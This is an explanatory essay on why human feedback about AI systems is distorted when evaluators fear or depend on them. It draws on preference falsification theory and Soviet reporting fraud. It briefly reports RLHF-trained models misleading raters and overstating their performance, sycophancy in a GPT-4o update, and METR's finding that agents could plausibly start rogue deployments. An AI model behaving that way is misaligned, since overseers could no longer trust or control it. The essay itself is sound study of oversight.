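# Distorted human feedback when evaluators fear or depend on the AI system they judge

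## How human judgements of an AI system are collected, and what can bend them

Human feedback on an AI system is any judgement of the system that somebody collects from people and acts on. Developers use it to train models and decide when to release them, and regulators and customers use it to decide how far to trust them. Feedback is distorted when people report something other than what they think because they fear or depend on the system or the organisation behind it. The term "evaluator" covers everyone who gives feedback, including workers who rate answers for pay, ordinary users, specialists who attack a system to find its faults, the developer's own employees, and outside organisations that test systems they did not build.

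### The four channels

Ratings are the most numerous kind of human judgement. The raters are typically crowdsourced workers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but companies also ask their customers. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The developer uses these choices to decide which behaviour training will strengthen. Ratings also inform decisions about releases. In a 2025 post, OpenAI described testing a candidate model with a small number of users before launch and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

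The best-known technique for turning ratings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents in three parts. Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that the answers raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. The fitting uses a formula that ties the gap between two numbers to the odds of a rater's choice. Last, they train the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model scores far more answers than any workforce could read, so a habit among the raters, such as politeness about a system they are afraid to criticise, continues to affect training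 after they have stopped rating.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 involved ratings in both roles. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, and it later judged that this change, combined with others, may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the launch that something was wrong, but the other signals looked fine. OpenAI launched the update anyway. Its explanation doesn't involve fear or dependence, but the episode is a warning that a few testers' concerns can count for little when many users are pleased.

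Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful or faulty behaviour before other people encounter it. Employees, contractors and invited specialists do it, and some outsiders work for bounties through platforms such as Mozilla's 0DIN, one of the reporting systems that *FLARE-AI* (2026) audits. The developer's staff read the findings and decide what to fix, what to block and whether the release can go ahead. A red-teamer claims that a product has a fault, which somebody must then spend time and money on, whereas a rater only places one answer above another. Colleagues usually know who reported the fault.

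Incident reports come in after a system has been released and has caused harm or come close to it. Users, bystanders and staff report to the company that runs the system, the police or the press. Companies must report the most serious cases to the authorities, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most capable models have 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database also accept reports from anyone. A report can lead to a repair, a withdrawal or an official inquiry. Even with automatic monitoring, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, according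 to Yan and colleagues (2025), whom Sidhu and colleagues cite.

Outside evaluations come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It prepared a private report for each company, let each company approve which of its non-public information could be disclosed, and then published its conclusions. Developers may change their safeguards in response to such evaluations, which also give lawmakers and the public information from inside the companies that they would otherwise lack.

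Lawmakers are starting to rely on this last channel. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. For now, Kalkar and colleagues argue, developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read.

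The effect of one person's silence differs a great deal across these channels. Thousands of people may rate a model, so a single timid rater changes almost nothing, and distortion matters only when the same pressure acts on many raters at once. But a serious fault may be noticed by only one red-teamer or staff member, and if that person says nothing, averaging everyone else's reports will not recover the finding.

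### Private and public judgement

The terms for this problem come from the economist Timur Kuran's book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, a person's private preference is "what he would express in the absence of social pressures", and his public preference is the one he conveys to others. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. In Kuran's model of when people do this, both options have drawbacks.

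An evaluator of an AI system also has a private judgement, which is what she would say if nothing depended on the answer, and a public judgement, which is what she reports. A distorted report is a public judgement that differs from the private one because of fear or dependence. Silence can be a public judgement too, since a red-teamer who finds a fault and files nothing has in effect reported that there was none.

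Under this definition, a distorted report can still be accurate. A frightened evaluator may be privately mistaken about the system, and her distorted report could then be closer to the facts than her honest one, even though it is no longer based on anything she observed.

### Four routes to the same high rating

Suppose a hospital tries out an AI system that writes discharge summaries, and asks four nurses to score one summary out of ten. All four give it a nine, even though it says "Allergies: none (chart checked)" and the patient is allergic to penicillin.

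Joan has forty summaries to read before her shift ends, and she skims past the line about allergies. Victor stops at it because most patients on this ward have some allergy, but he takes "chart checked" as proof that the line is right and moves on. Sunita has no settled idea of what makes a summary good, and last week she gave a nearly identical one a five. Paul knows the patient, sees the mistake and thinks the summary deserves a three. But he may hesitate to give it that score, because his manager chose the system, the hospital has already dismissed the clerks who used to write summaries, and his name is on the form.

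Paul's nine is the only distorted report. Joan made an honest error and the system's output deceived Victor, but both reported what they thought. Sunita had no private judgement that her report could distort. Anyone who receives only the marks sees four nines and cannot tell which nurse needs more time and which needs protection.

Honest errors like Joan's are common. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that evaluators have limited time, context and mental bandwidth, and that the comparisons that matter most for alignment are often hard. Even with full information and no deadline, people can judge hard tasks badly, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

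Deception, in the sense that applies to Victor, doesn't require an intention to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. After ordinary RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often. The false positive rate rose by 24.1% on a set of reading questions and by 18.3% on a set of programming problems. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that when raters see only part of what a system did, under some conditions RLHF is certain to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, makes a show of justifying itself, or does both.

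Some evaluators give inconsistent ratings to the same or similar material. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of human ratings for cases where one person had scored similar material more than once. In the first dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates. In the second, people rated how harmful prompts were, including pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. For 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety system a harm score of 100 under one wording and 0 under another. Some of this inconsistency could be honest error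 caused by inattention, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and that it varied with the content and phrasing.

In their results, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, rating content about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This complicates the search for distorted reports, because an analyst with only the averages could easily mistake that leniency for fear or loyalty.

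As a remedy, Ghafouri and colleagues propose finding unformed views by asking the same question twice and checking whether the answers agree. They concede that such checks miss an annotator who consistently applies an unusual reading of the question, and the checks would probably also miss an evaluator under steady pressure. Paul will give the summary a nine every time, for as long as his manager can read the form, so consistency checks would flag Sunita but treat Paul as a reliable rater.

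### Where the pressure comes from

Some evaluators may fear the system itself. A user might expect an assistant to treat her worse after a bad rating, or an employee might expect to work under the system's direction eventually and suspect that it keeps a record. Such expectations can change what evaluators report even if they are wrong. Some worries about AI agents do have a basis. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. This finding is about control, and is not evidence that anyone has softened a judgement out of fear.

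Fear of the institution is easier to document, because institutions can visibly punish people. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The headline on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) links the dismissals to staff who took part in investigating a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the three warned their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Colleagues can grow careful simply because they cannot tell from outside which account is right.

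Dependence can distort an evaluator's judgement without any threat. The plainest form is financial, since a paid rater wants the next batch of work and a testing firm wants the next contract. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators accept no payment or reward contingent on their findings. That rule does not address the hope of repeat business, although the signatories also ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies. People can also have a financial tie without knowing it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the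 day OpenAI announced a model's results on the benchmark.

Outside evaluators also need access, which the companies they judge can grant or withhold. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this shaped the design of its assessment and smaller decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It let companies withdraw silently and set itself a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author with no ties to the companies might have cut those claims too, so the omissions are weak evidence that the relationships influenced METR. The high bar for contesting redactions is stronger evidence, because METR attributes it to those relationships.

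AI companies have since given evaluators more access, on terms the companies set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR, for a pilot. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An evaluator who has waited years for this kind of access has something to lose by writing an unwelcome report.

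Users are more likely than professional evaluators to depend on a system for their work or to be attached to it. A programmer who can no longer meet deadlines without an AI assistant has a reason not to file a report that might get it suspended. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may fear that complaints will lead the company to alter it. These cases also complicate the definition of a distorted report, because a person who needs a system may come to believe that it is good, and her public judgement then matches her private one. Anonymity would not change her feedback, though it is no more reliable than Paul's.

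Pressure can also make judgements too harsh. A translator may privately find a system excellent but mark it down because colleagues would treat praise as betrayal, or because a good score might lead to them all losing their jobs. A bounty hunter earns money by finding faults, and so has a reason to exaggerate small ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database keeps a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports. This is sensible if the danger is under-reporting, but less so if it is padding. Kalkar and colleagues warn that ideology, as well as industry, could capture independent evaluation. Marking down all the favourable judgements a little therefore won't correct the distortion. The right correction depends on who was under pressure and from which side, which the judgements themselves don't show.

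## Predicting who will misreport: the theory of preference falsification

Anyone who collects judgements therefore has to predict from the evaluators' circumstances who is likely to misreport. Kuran's theory of preference falsification offers a way to do this. It starts with one person deciding what to say in public. Kuran applied it first to open voting and later to revolutions.

### What a speaker weighs

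Kuran's *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987) models people who must openly declare which policy they favour while pressure groups compete for their support. Each person may care which policy wins, but she also cares how others will reward or punish her for what she says, and she gets some satisfaction from speaking her mind, which Kuran calls integrity. *Quick Take*, a newsletter post about the paper, quotes his reason for including integrity, which is that people sometimes oppose a popular policy even though they know that they can't stop it and that their reputation will suffer. They must value speaking for its own sake, so they lose something when they keep quiet.

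Two years later Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wrote the choice as a sum. Let *x* be a person's private position on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* the position she declares. She chooses the *y* that gives the highest value of

$$V = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

where *R* is what she gains in reputation by declaring *y*, and *N* is her satisfaction from integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The reward for joining a side grows with the number of people already on it.

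Kuran leaves the outcome out of this sum because one ordinary person's declaration has so little influence on who governs that she treats the result as given. Much the same is true of a rater. Suppose she would pay £1,000 to see an unsafe model withheld, and her honest rating would raise the chance of that by one in ten thousand. Her concern for safety then makes honesty worth 10p to her. If honesty also carries a 2% risk of losing £200 of future work, its expected cost is £4. Unless she values speaking her mind at more than £3.90, she will give the rating her client wants, even though she sincerely worries about the model.

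Honest reporting can be worth the risk for a red-teamer who alone has found a serious fault. If her report raises the chance that the model is withheld by 25 percentage points, the same concern for safety makes reporting worth £250 to her. Her risk is probably larger too, since colleagues will know who filed the report, but she can't reasonably ignore her effect on whether the model is withheld. Kuran's simplification therefore suits raters better than red-teamers.

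Ho (2020), in *Optimal (Non-)Repression Under Preference Falsification*, puts this calculation in a form simple enough to work by hand. Applied to evaluators, the model rewards someone who thinks a system is unsafe with the share of people she expects to give the same public answer as she does, minus a penalty δ if she hides her view by calling the system safe. If everyone takes one side or the other, she calls it unsafe once she expects at least (1 − δ)/2 of people to do the same. That threshold is 30% when δ is 0.4 and 10% when δ is 0.8. When δ is 1, she calls the system unsafe even if she expects to be alone.

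That percentage is her threshold. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes Kuran's version as the point where the external cost of joining the opposition falls below the internal cost of pretending. In Ho's formula, nobody who thinks the system unsafe has a threshold above 50%, because both sides reward their supporters at the same rate. Kuran lets the rates differ. This seems more realistic when one side is the evaluator's employer, and it allows much higher thresholds.

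### Ten evaluators who agree

People differ in how much they value speaking their minds and how much they stand to lose, so even people who privately agree can have different thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that a group's behavior can depend heavily on the exact mix of thresholds. His example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters, but a panel of ten evaluators is enough to show the effect.

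Suppose ten evaluators all privately think a system is unsafe, but each has a different threshold for saying so, meaning the number of others who must speak first. The thresholds run from zero to nine. The evaluator with a threshold of zero speaks, which is enough for the second evaluator to speak, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the evaluator with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, only the first evaluator speaks. Reported concern falls from 100% to 10%, even though all ten still think the system is unsafe and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

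Someone reading the two sets of reports would probably conclude that the first panel had found a dangerous system and that the second included one crank. Granovetter imagined newspapers making the same mistake about his two crowds, blaming radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other. He warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Real panels are unlikely to be this sensitive to gaps between thresholds. In the example each person follows her threshold exactly, but Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. If any one of the nine silent evaluators voices her doubts by accident, two people have spoken, and the rest follow one after another. But this requires the evaluators to hear one another. Paid raters who work alone at home usually don't, so one rater's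 accidental candour doesn't lead others to speak up.

In Kuran's model, people decide whether to speak based on how much support they expect, then revise that expectation when they see how many others spoke. In one case, people expect 70% to side openly with the opposition, but only 20% find it worthwhile to do so at that level of expected support. Expectations drop, fewer people speak, and open opposition falls to nothing. Another case has a tipping point at 20%. If people expect less open opposition than that, it dies away, and if they expect more, it grows until everyone has joined. Private discontent alone doesn't start the process. In another example, a fifth of the population is as opposed to the government as the scale allows, but nobody says so.

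### When silence passes for agreement

The first danger in reading the reports is a false consensus. Kuran concluded that a policy with few private supporters can win strong public support, and a panel could likewise unanimously approve an AI system that few of its members privately support. On a panel of ten, each evaluator may hide her doubts because the other nine appear to approve, even though they may be hiding doubts for the same reason.

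Such a consensus can also collapse quickly. Kuran recounts that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, and that the Shah had fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had privately doubted that it would succeed. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's article on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, argues that people there had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The New Republic's review of Kuran's book quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the change, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere."

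The trigger can be a concession. Kuran attributes the revolutions in France and Iran largely to governments easing repression, which let people discover how many others shared their anger. An AI company that opens a safer channel for complaints should expect something similar. Complaints may jump in the first month even though the system is no worse, and a manager who reads the jump as a decline in quality could wrongly blame the latest update or decide that the channel was a mistake.

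People may still misreport their views after public opinion reverses. Kuran notes that once a revolution has won, it is prudent for people to exaggerate how early and how bravely they opposed the old regime, and that some of the new regime's supporters privately preferred the old one. Similarly, if an AI system falls out of favour, some of the evaluators who now condemn it may be protecting themselves, as they were when they praised it.

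Long silences also stop people from learning. A developer can't repair a fault that nobody reports, and new evaluators who learn from their predecessors' ratings will learn to overlook it too. Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that doubts people never hear in public eventually fade from private thought. Evaluators whose doubts have faded in this way believe the ratings they give.

### Reporting to a boss

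Kuran's speakers face a crowd, but many evaluators answer mainly to one person. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a boss can destroy the information she is paying for without threatening anybody. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the assumptions. A boss wants to know some number. A worker can estimate it, and the harder he works, the better his estimate. The boss already has a rougher one. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so she can reward good work only by paying the worker according to how close his estimate is to hers.

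Suppose a worker is estimating how often an AI system fails, and his tests suggest 12%. If he has no idea what his boss thinks, 12% is also his best guess at her figure, because both are estimating the same thing. He can then try to match her figure by reporting his own result honestly. But if he hears her tell a meeting that the system hardly ever fails, his best guess at her figure drops to perhaps 6%, so he reports 6%. She takes this as independent support for her view, though it partly reflects her own opinion. She can't correct for this unless she knows how much he had learned about her view.

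A firm in this position has to trade effort against honesty, and Prendergast found that it may do best to give up incentive pay altogether. He also expected the pressure to conform to lead firms to centralise decisions more. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that firms can avoid the trade-off by using a kind of contract they designed, under which the worker both makes the effort and tells the truth. But a firm that pays raters only for matching a supervisor's answers still has the problem Prendergast described. The risk is greatest for judgements that will never be checked, because the firm can pay for accuracy only if the right answer eventually comes out.

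*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models how concern for reputation affects advice, with no role for pay. An adviser receives a signal about which of two equally likely states of the world is true. The signal is right more often than not, but she can't prove what she saw. She reports to a decision-maker, who later learns the truth and then consults her about a new question. A "good" adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, while a "bad" one pushes for the same decision every time. The decision-maker can't tell which kind she is.

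In a hypothetical example, an outside evaluator tests a system that is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and her tests give the correct result 75% of the time. The company wants the right answer and thinks she is equally likely to be impartial or opposed to AI. If impartial evaluators always report honestly and opponents always call for delay, whatever they find, Morris's formulas give the following results.

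| What she reports | What turns out to be true | Company's belief that she is impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Either | rises from 50% to 100% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | falls from 50% to 43% |
| Unsafe | Safe | falls from 50% to 20% |

The evaluator loses standing by giving a warning that proves correct. Her warning also has little effect, raising the company's estimate of the danger only from 50% to 58%, whereas an all-clear would have lowered it to 25%.

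Morris proved that whenever the advice carries any information, giving the message that a biased adviser would favour always lowers the speaker's reputation, whether or not the message is true. An impartial evaluator may care about this only because she expects to test a more dangerous system next year and wants the company to listen to her then, so she lets this year's fault pass. But if impartial evaluators withhold warnings, a warning looks even more like the work of an opponent, and opponents start withholding them too. When future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the reports convey nothing. Information is therefore most reliably lost when the present decision matters least, which suggests that evaluators will stop reporting minor faults first. That is reasonable for one evaluator, but less so for a developer who needs to see small faults accumulate.

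Kuran's speaker keeps quiet because her voice is too small to matter, while Morris's adviser does so because she expects her voice to matter later. An organiser therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting people who care more. The direction of the distortion also depends on what people suspect. If the public thinks an evaluator may be under the developer's influence, praising the system damages her reputation, so she has a reason to be too harsh.

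Morris's result depends heavily on the assumption that the adviser can't prove what she saw. If she could, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. A red-teamer who can reproduce a fault on demand is therefore much better placed to report it honestly than one who has only a hunch, like the testers who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its launch. The result also depends on which biases the adviser might have. If she might be biased in either direction, with equal likelihood, honest reporting can survive when there are only two possible messages. On a finer scale, such as marks out of ten, Morris expected reports to bunch in the middle.

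Hiding an evaluator's identity from the next decision-maker would remove her motive to protect her reputation. But biased advisers would also lose their reason to restrain themselves, and nobody would learn which advisers were biased. Morris found that the overall effect could be good or bad.

### What critics have questioned

Few reviewers of Kuran's book denied that people falsify their preferences. Frank (1996), in *The Political Economy of Preference Falsification*, called the book splendid and its model one that most economists could live with, and Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, ranks the concept among the most important in recent social science. The disagreement is partly about how common falsification is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in his review *The ever‐shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), found the case compelling but doubted that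 falsification is widespread enough to support the most sweeping conclusions. Surveys in which people admit to it, such as one of American students that Econlib reports, don't settle how common it is, because respondents may be saying what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

Misreporting may also change what people privately think. Kuran takes a person's private preference as given when she decides what to say. According to an abstract, Elster's 1996 review of *Private Truths, Public Lies* raises the role of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of saying one thing and thinking another. People can relieve that discomfort by changing what they think. Paul, the nurse who knowingly overrated a discharge summary, may come to believe that the summaries are good after a year of rating them nine.

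Kuran's work offers a partial answer. The private preference has to stay fixed only while a person chooses her words. Over longer periods he lets it shift, for example with economic change or under the influence of persuasive leaders, and in the book he lets it respond to public talk as well. This keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't help an organiser who waits a year to ask Paul in confidence and finds that he no longer has any hidden doubt. The theory helps even less with raters like Paul's colleague Sunita, who never had a settled view. It applies much better to a red-teamer who has watched a system fail than to a rater choosing between two bland paragraphs.

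The same abstract distinguishes peer pressure from coercion from above. In the panel of ten, peer pressure weakens as colleagues change sides. But if the evaluators fear a manager who is able and willing to dismiss all ten, the last to speak is no safer than the first, and no cascade will start however many of them agree.

Some false consensus may be sincere. Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, models groups whose members choose how to interpret bad news. He finds that wishful thinking spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the others, because the truth then becomes more painful to face. A team whose jobs all depend on one AI product might talk itself into trusting it. Public ratings could be identical under Kuran's theory and Bénabou's, but Kuran's evaluators would admit their doubts in a confidential interview, while Bénabou's would repeat their praise because they believe it.

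Thresholds can also work in reverse, with people less likely to act when they expect more others to. Ho notes a rival line of research in which people stay home when they expect a large protest because they would rather leave the burden to others. Fault reports may often work this way. An engineer who assumes that three colleagues have already filed the bug might file nothing, to save an hour rather than out of fear. Whether one report encourages the next or replaces it probably depends on what deters people from reporting. Expecting others to report makes people more willing to do so if they mainly fear punishment, but less willing if they mainly want to save time.

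People can also be too quick to see falsification, attributing any unanimous praise to fear if they distrust a system or any wave of criticism to a bandwagon if they support it. Kuran's definition gives some protection because it equates a private preference with what a person would say in a secret ballot. Anyone alleging falsification is therefore claiming a gap between public and secret answers, which somebody could try to measure.

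### Questions for an organiser of feedback

Before collecting judgements, an organiser can use these models to look for trouble in the arrangements themselves:

- Who will learn what each evaluator said, and what could that person do to her or for her? A promise of confidentiality counts only as far as the evaluators believe it.
- How much can one report change? Where the honest answer is "almost nothing", even a small penalty will probably decide what people say.
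- Do evaluators see one another's reports, and who goes first? If a senior colleague opens with praise, the people with low thresholds may never speak.
- Does anyone's pay or next contract depend on matching a supervisor, a client or the majority? If so, do the evaluators know or guess what the expected answer is?
- What would a biased person say here? An honest evaluator who has reached the same conclusion will hesitate to report it, and the organiser should work out in advance which finding that is.
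- Can an evaluator demonstrate what she found, or does she have to ask people to trust her impression? Impressions need more protection.
- How long have the evaluators been giving these answers? After months of public praise it may be too late to ask what they privately think, and the organiser may need people who have never had to take a side.

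## What planned economies show about false reports

Models such as Kuran's and Prendergast's predict who will misreport, but not by how much or how many people will help sustain the false reports. Records from the Soviet planned economy contain some figures, because investigators sometimes checked what a factory or farm had really produced. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses court and party archives to study how managers falsified their output between 1943 and 1962.

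### Why managers lied and others helped

Soviet planners gave every factory and farm a legally binding production quota. A director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and up to 200% in some cases. The rest of the management team also gained when the plan was met, and repeated failure could damage a career. A manager at 99% therefore had a strong incentive to report the missing 1% as produced. Russians called this fictional output *pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on".

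The mildest method was to hide reserves from the planners and draw on them when needed. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields by growing cotton on land it hadn't declared. Other managers counted the next month's output toward the current month's plan. A tank factory in Cheliabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had met its August plan, but it didn't complete that plan until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to produce, but on 2 October it reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan.

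Some managers and officials passed off defective goods as sound. In the last days of 1960, Cheliabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The city administration had shared out a million-rouble bonus for the previous year's construction.

The most elaborate frauds required two parties to cooperate. In November 1960 the leaders of Ovruch district, in Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which the farms were supposed to store until spring. The state procurement office paid the farms 340 roubles a tonne. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so under the agreement they bought them back at 700 roubles a tonne. On paper, both sides had met their plans, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes. Farms elsewhere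 bought butter from city shops and sold it to the state a second time.

Sellers needed buyers to collude because buyers were the first to notice when goods failed to arrive. Some buyers did it for goodwill or a favour, and others because a fictional delivery helped them meet their own plan. A buyer's receipt looked like independent confirmation to Moscow, but the buyer had an interest in the claim.

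Regional party leaders also had reason not to expose fraud, because they won promotion by reporting that the factories and farms below them had met their plans. When the tank factory fell behind, the provincial party secretary told its director to make up the shortfall quietly.

### The size of the frauds and the punishments

Harrison used two sets of cases. The first contains 59 court summaries from a government drive against *pripiski* in 1946–47, which led to 160 trials. The second contains 88 complaints, covering 1943 to 1962, that party investigators found to be true.

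| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average public loss | 124,000 roubles | 1.7 million roubles |
| Average number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Most people accused in one case | 12 | 76 |

For comparison, the average monthly wage was about 570 roubles in 1946 and 1,000 in 1961. The shares of the plan come from only 10 trials and 29 investigations. All the figures describe frauds that somebody caught and thought worth pursuing, so the typical false report was probably much smaller. Soviet emigrants told Western researchers that small exaggerations were routine, while large ones were rare because they were dangerous.

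Harrison also found fewer medium-sized conspiracies than he expected, given the number of small and large ones. He infers that groups of three to five were best at avoiding detection, since they had enough members to back up a story but not so many that one was likely to betray the others. This evidence is indirect, because groups of that size may have been less common.

Punishment was severe during the 1946–47 drive and usually mild in normal times. Over four months of the drive, courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants, sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. Each additional accomplice added about five months to the average sentence, while the size of the fraud had a less reliable effect. In normal times, the party settled four out of five cases with a transfer to another post or something milder, and considered prosecution in only one in seven. Harrison found no relationship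 between these penalties and the size of the fraud.

One reason for the leniency was that experienced managers were scarce. Even loyal managers had to break rules to get anything done, so their superiors often couldn't tell them from selfish ones. Punishing a manager for falsely claiming to have met an impossible target might also have meant admitting that the target was impossible. Connections also seem to have helped managers avoid trial. The fifth of the population living nearest to Moscow accounted for about half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials.

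Soviet leaders praised whistleblowers in principle, but Nicholas Lampert's studies, which Harrison draws on, found that whistleblowers could expect few rewards and many penalties. They usually wrote to distant authorities to complain about colleagues and immediate bosses. Retaliation of the kind modern whistleblower laws try to prevent was normal, and the authorities knew about it. In the late 1950s the party's control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year from members about abuses and injustices. It chose about 1,000 to investigate and sent the rest back to local authorities, where the accused might well have friends.

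Insiders still exposed some frauds. The tank factory's scheme was probably discovered because the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew it hadn't earned the prize began to grumble.

### The Riazan affair

Only one case became a national scandal. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the country to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965. That would require raising meat deliveries from 8 million tonnes a year to more than 20 million.

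Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of the rural province of Riazan, promised to triple its meat production in a year. According to Wikipedia's *Ryazan miracle*, he told Khrushchev this in person in October 1958. Khrushchev rushed the promise into print in the party newspaper, *Pravda*, in January 1959, over the objections of the party's agricultural department. Riazan received several awards before it had started on the plan.

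Other provinces made similar promises, and at first reported deliveries rose sharply. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as if they had already happened, and counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed from province to province. One province could meet its target by buying meat from its neighbours, but not once the neighbours were doing the same.

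The deception left Riazan's collective farms with 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million by October 1960. Many could not pay their peasants, who stopped coming to work. People did not get the promised meat. Larionov shot himself. The scandal became public in January 1961, and the party disgraced other regional leaders and sent a few for trial. In May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's colleagues still held the affair against him when they removed him in 1964. According to *Scandal in Riazan*, his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, told Khrushchev he was to blame for it.

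Harrison argues that once Khrushchev had endorsed the promise, fraud was not the worst possible outcome, because Larionov could have met more of the target honestly only by slaughtering even more animals, leaving less meat for later years. Anyone who discovers false reports should therefore examine the target as well as the people who missed it.

### Exaggeration that changes with pressure

Western economists knew that Soviet managers exaggerated, and had to decide whether the official statistics were still useful. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove proposed what he called the law of "equal cheating". He saw no reason for managers to falsify more in one year than in another. If they falsified equally each year, the figures would overstate how much the country produced but not how fast production was growing.

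Suppose a factory makes 100 tonnes of steel one year and 95 the next. If the manager exaggerates by 20% both years, he reports 120 tonnes and then 114, and a reader can still see that output fell by 5%. But if he is more frightened in the second year and exaggerates by 30%, he reports 123.5 tonnes, and the fall looks like a 3% rise.

Harrison found that the party's fraud cases came in three waves, which peaked during the war, in 1952, and in 1960. Harrison concludes that fraud itself increased in the years with more cases, because the frauds were also larger in those years, whereas more zealous investigators would have turned up smaller ones. The control commission later apologised for having neglected warnings about false reports in agriculture. *Scandal in Riazan* links heavier over-reporting to leaders who wanted extraordinary results in record time. Harrison thinks long-run growth rates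 are still fairly reliable, partly because many schemes only moved output from one month to another, but that the figures for particular years may be misleading.

A developer that compares ratings across versions of an AI system relies on something like Nove's law. If raters always give two points too many, the developer can still tell whether the new version is better. But if staff become more nervous about criticising the system as a launch approaches, scores will rise in the final weeks whether or not the system has improved.

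### Hiding good results

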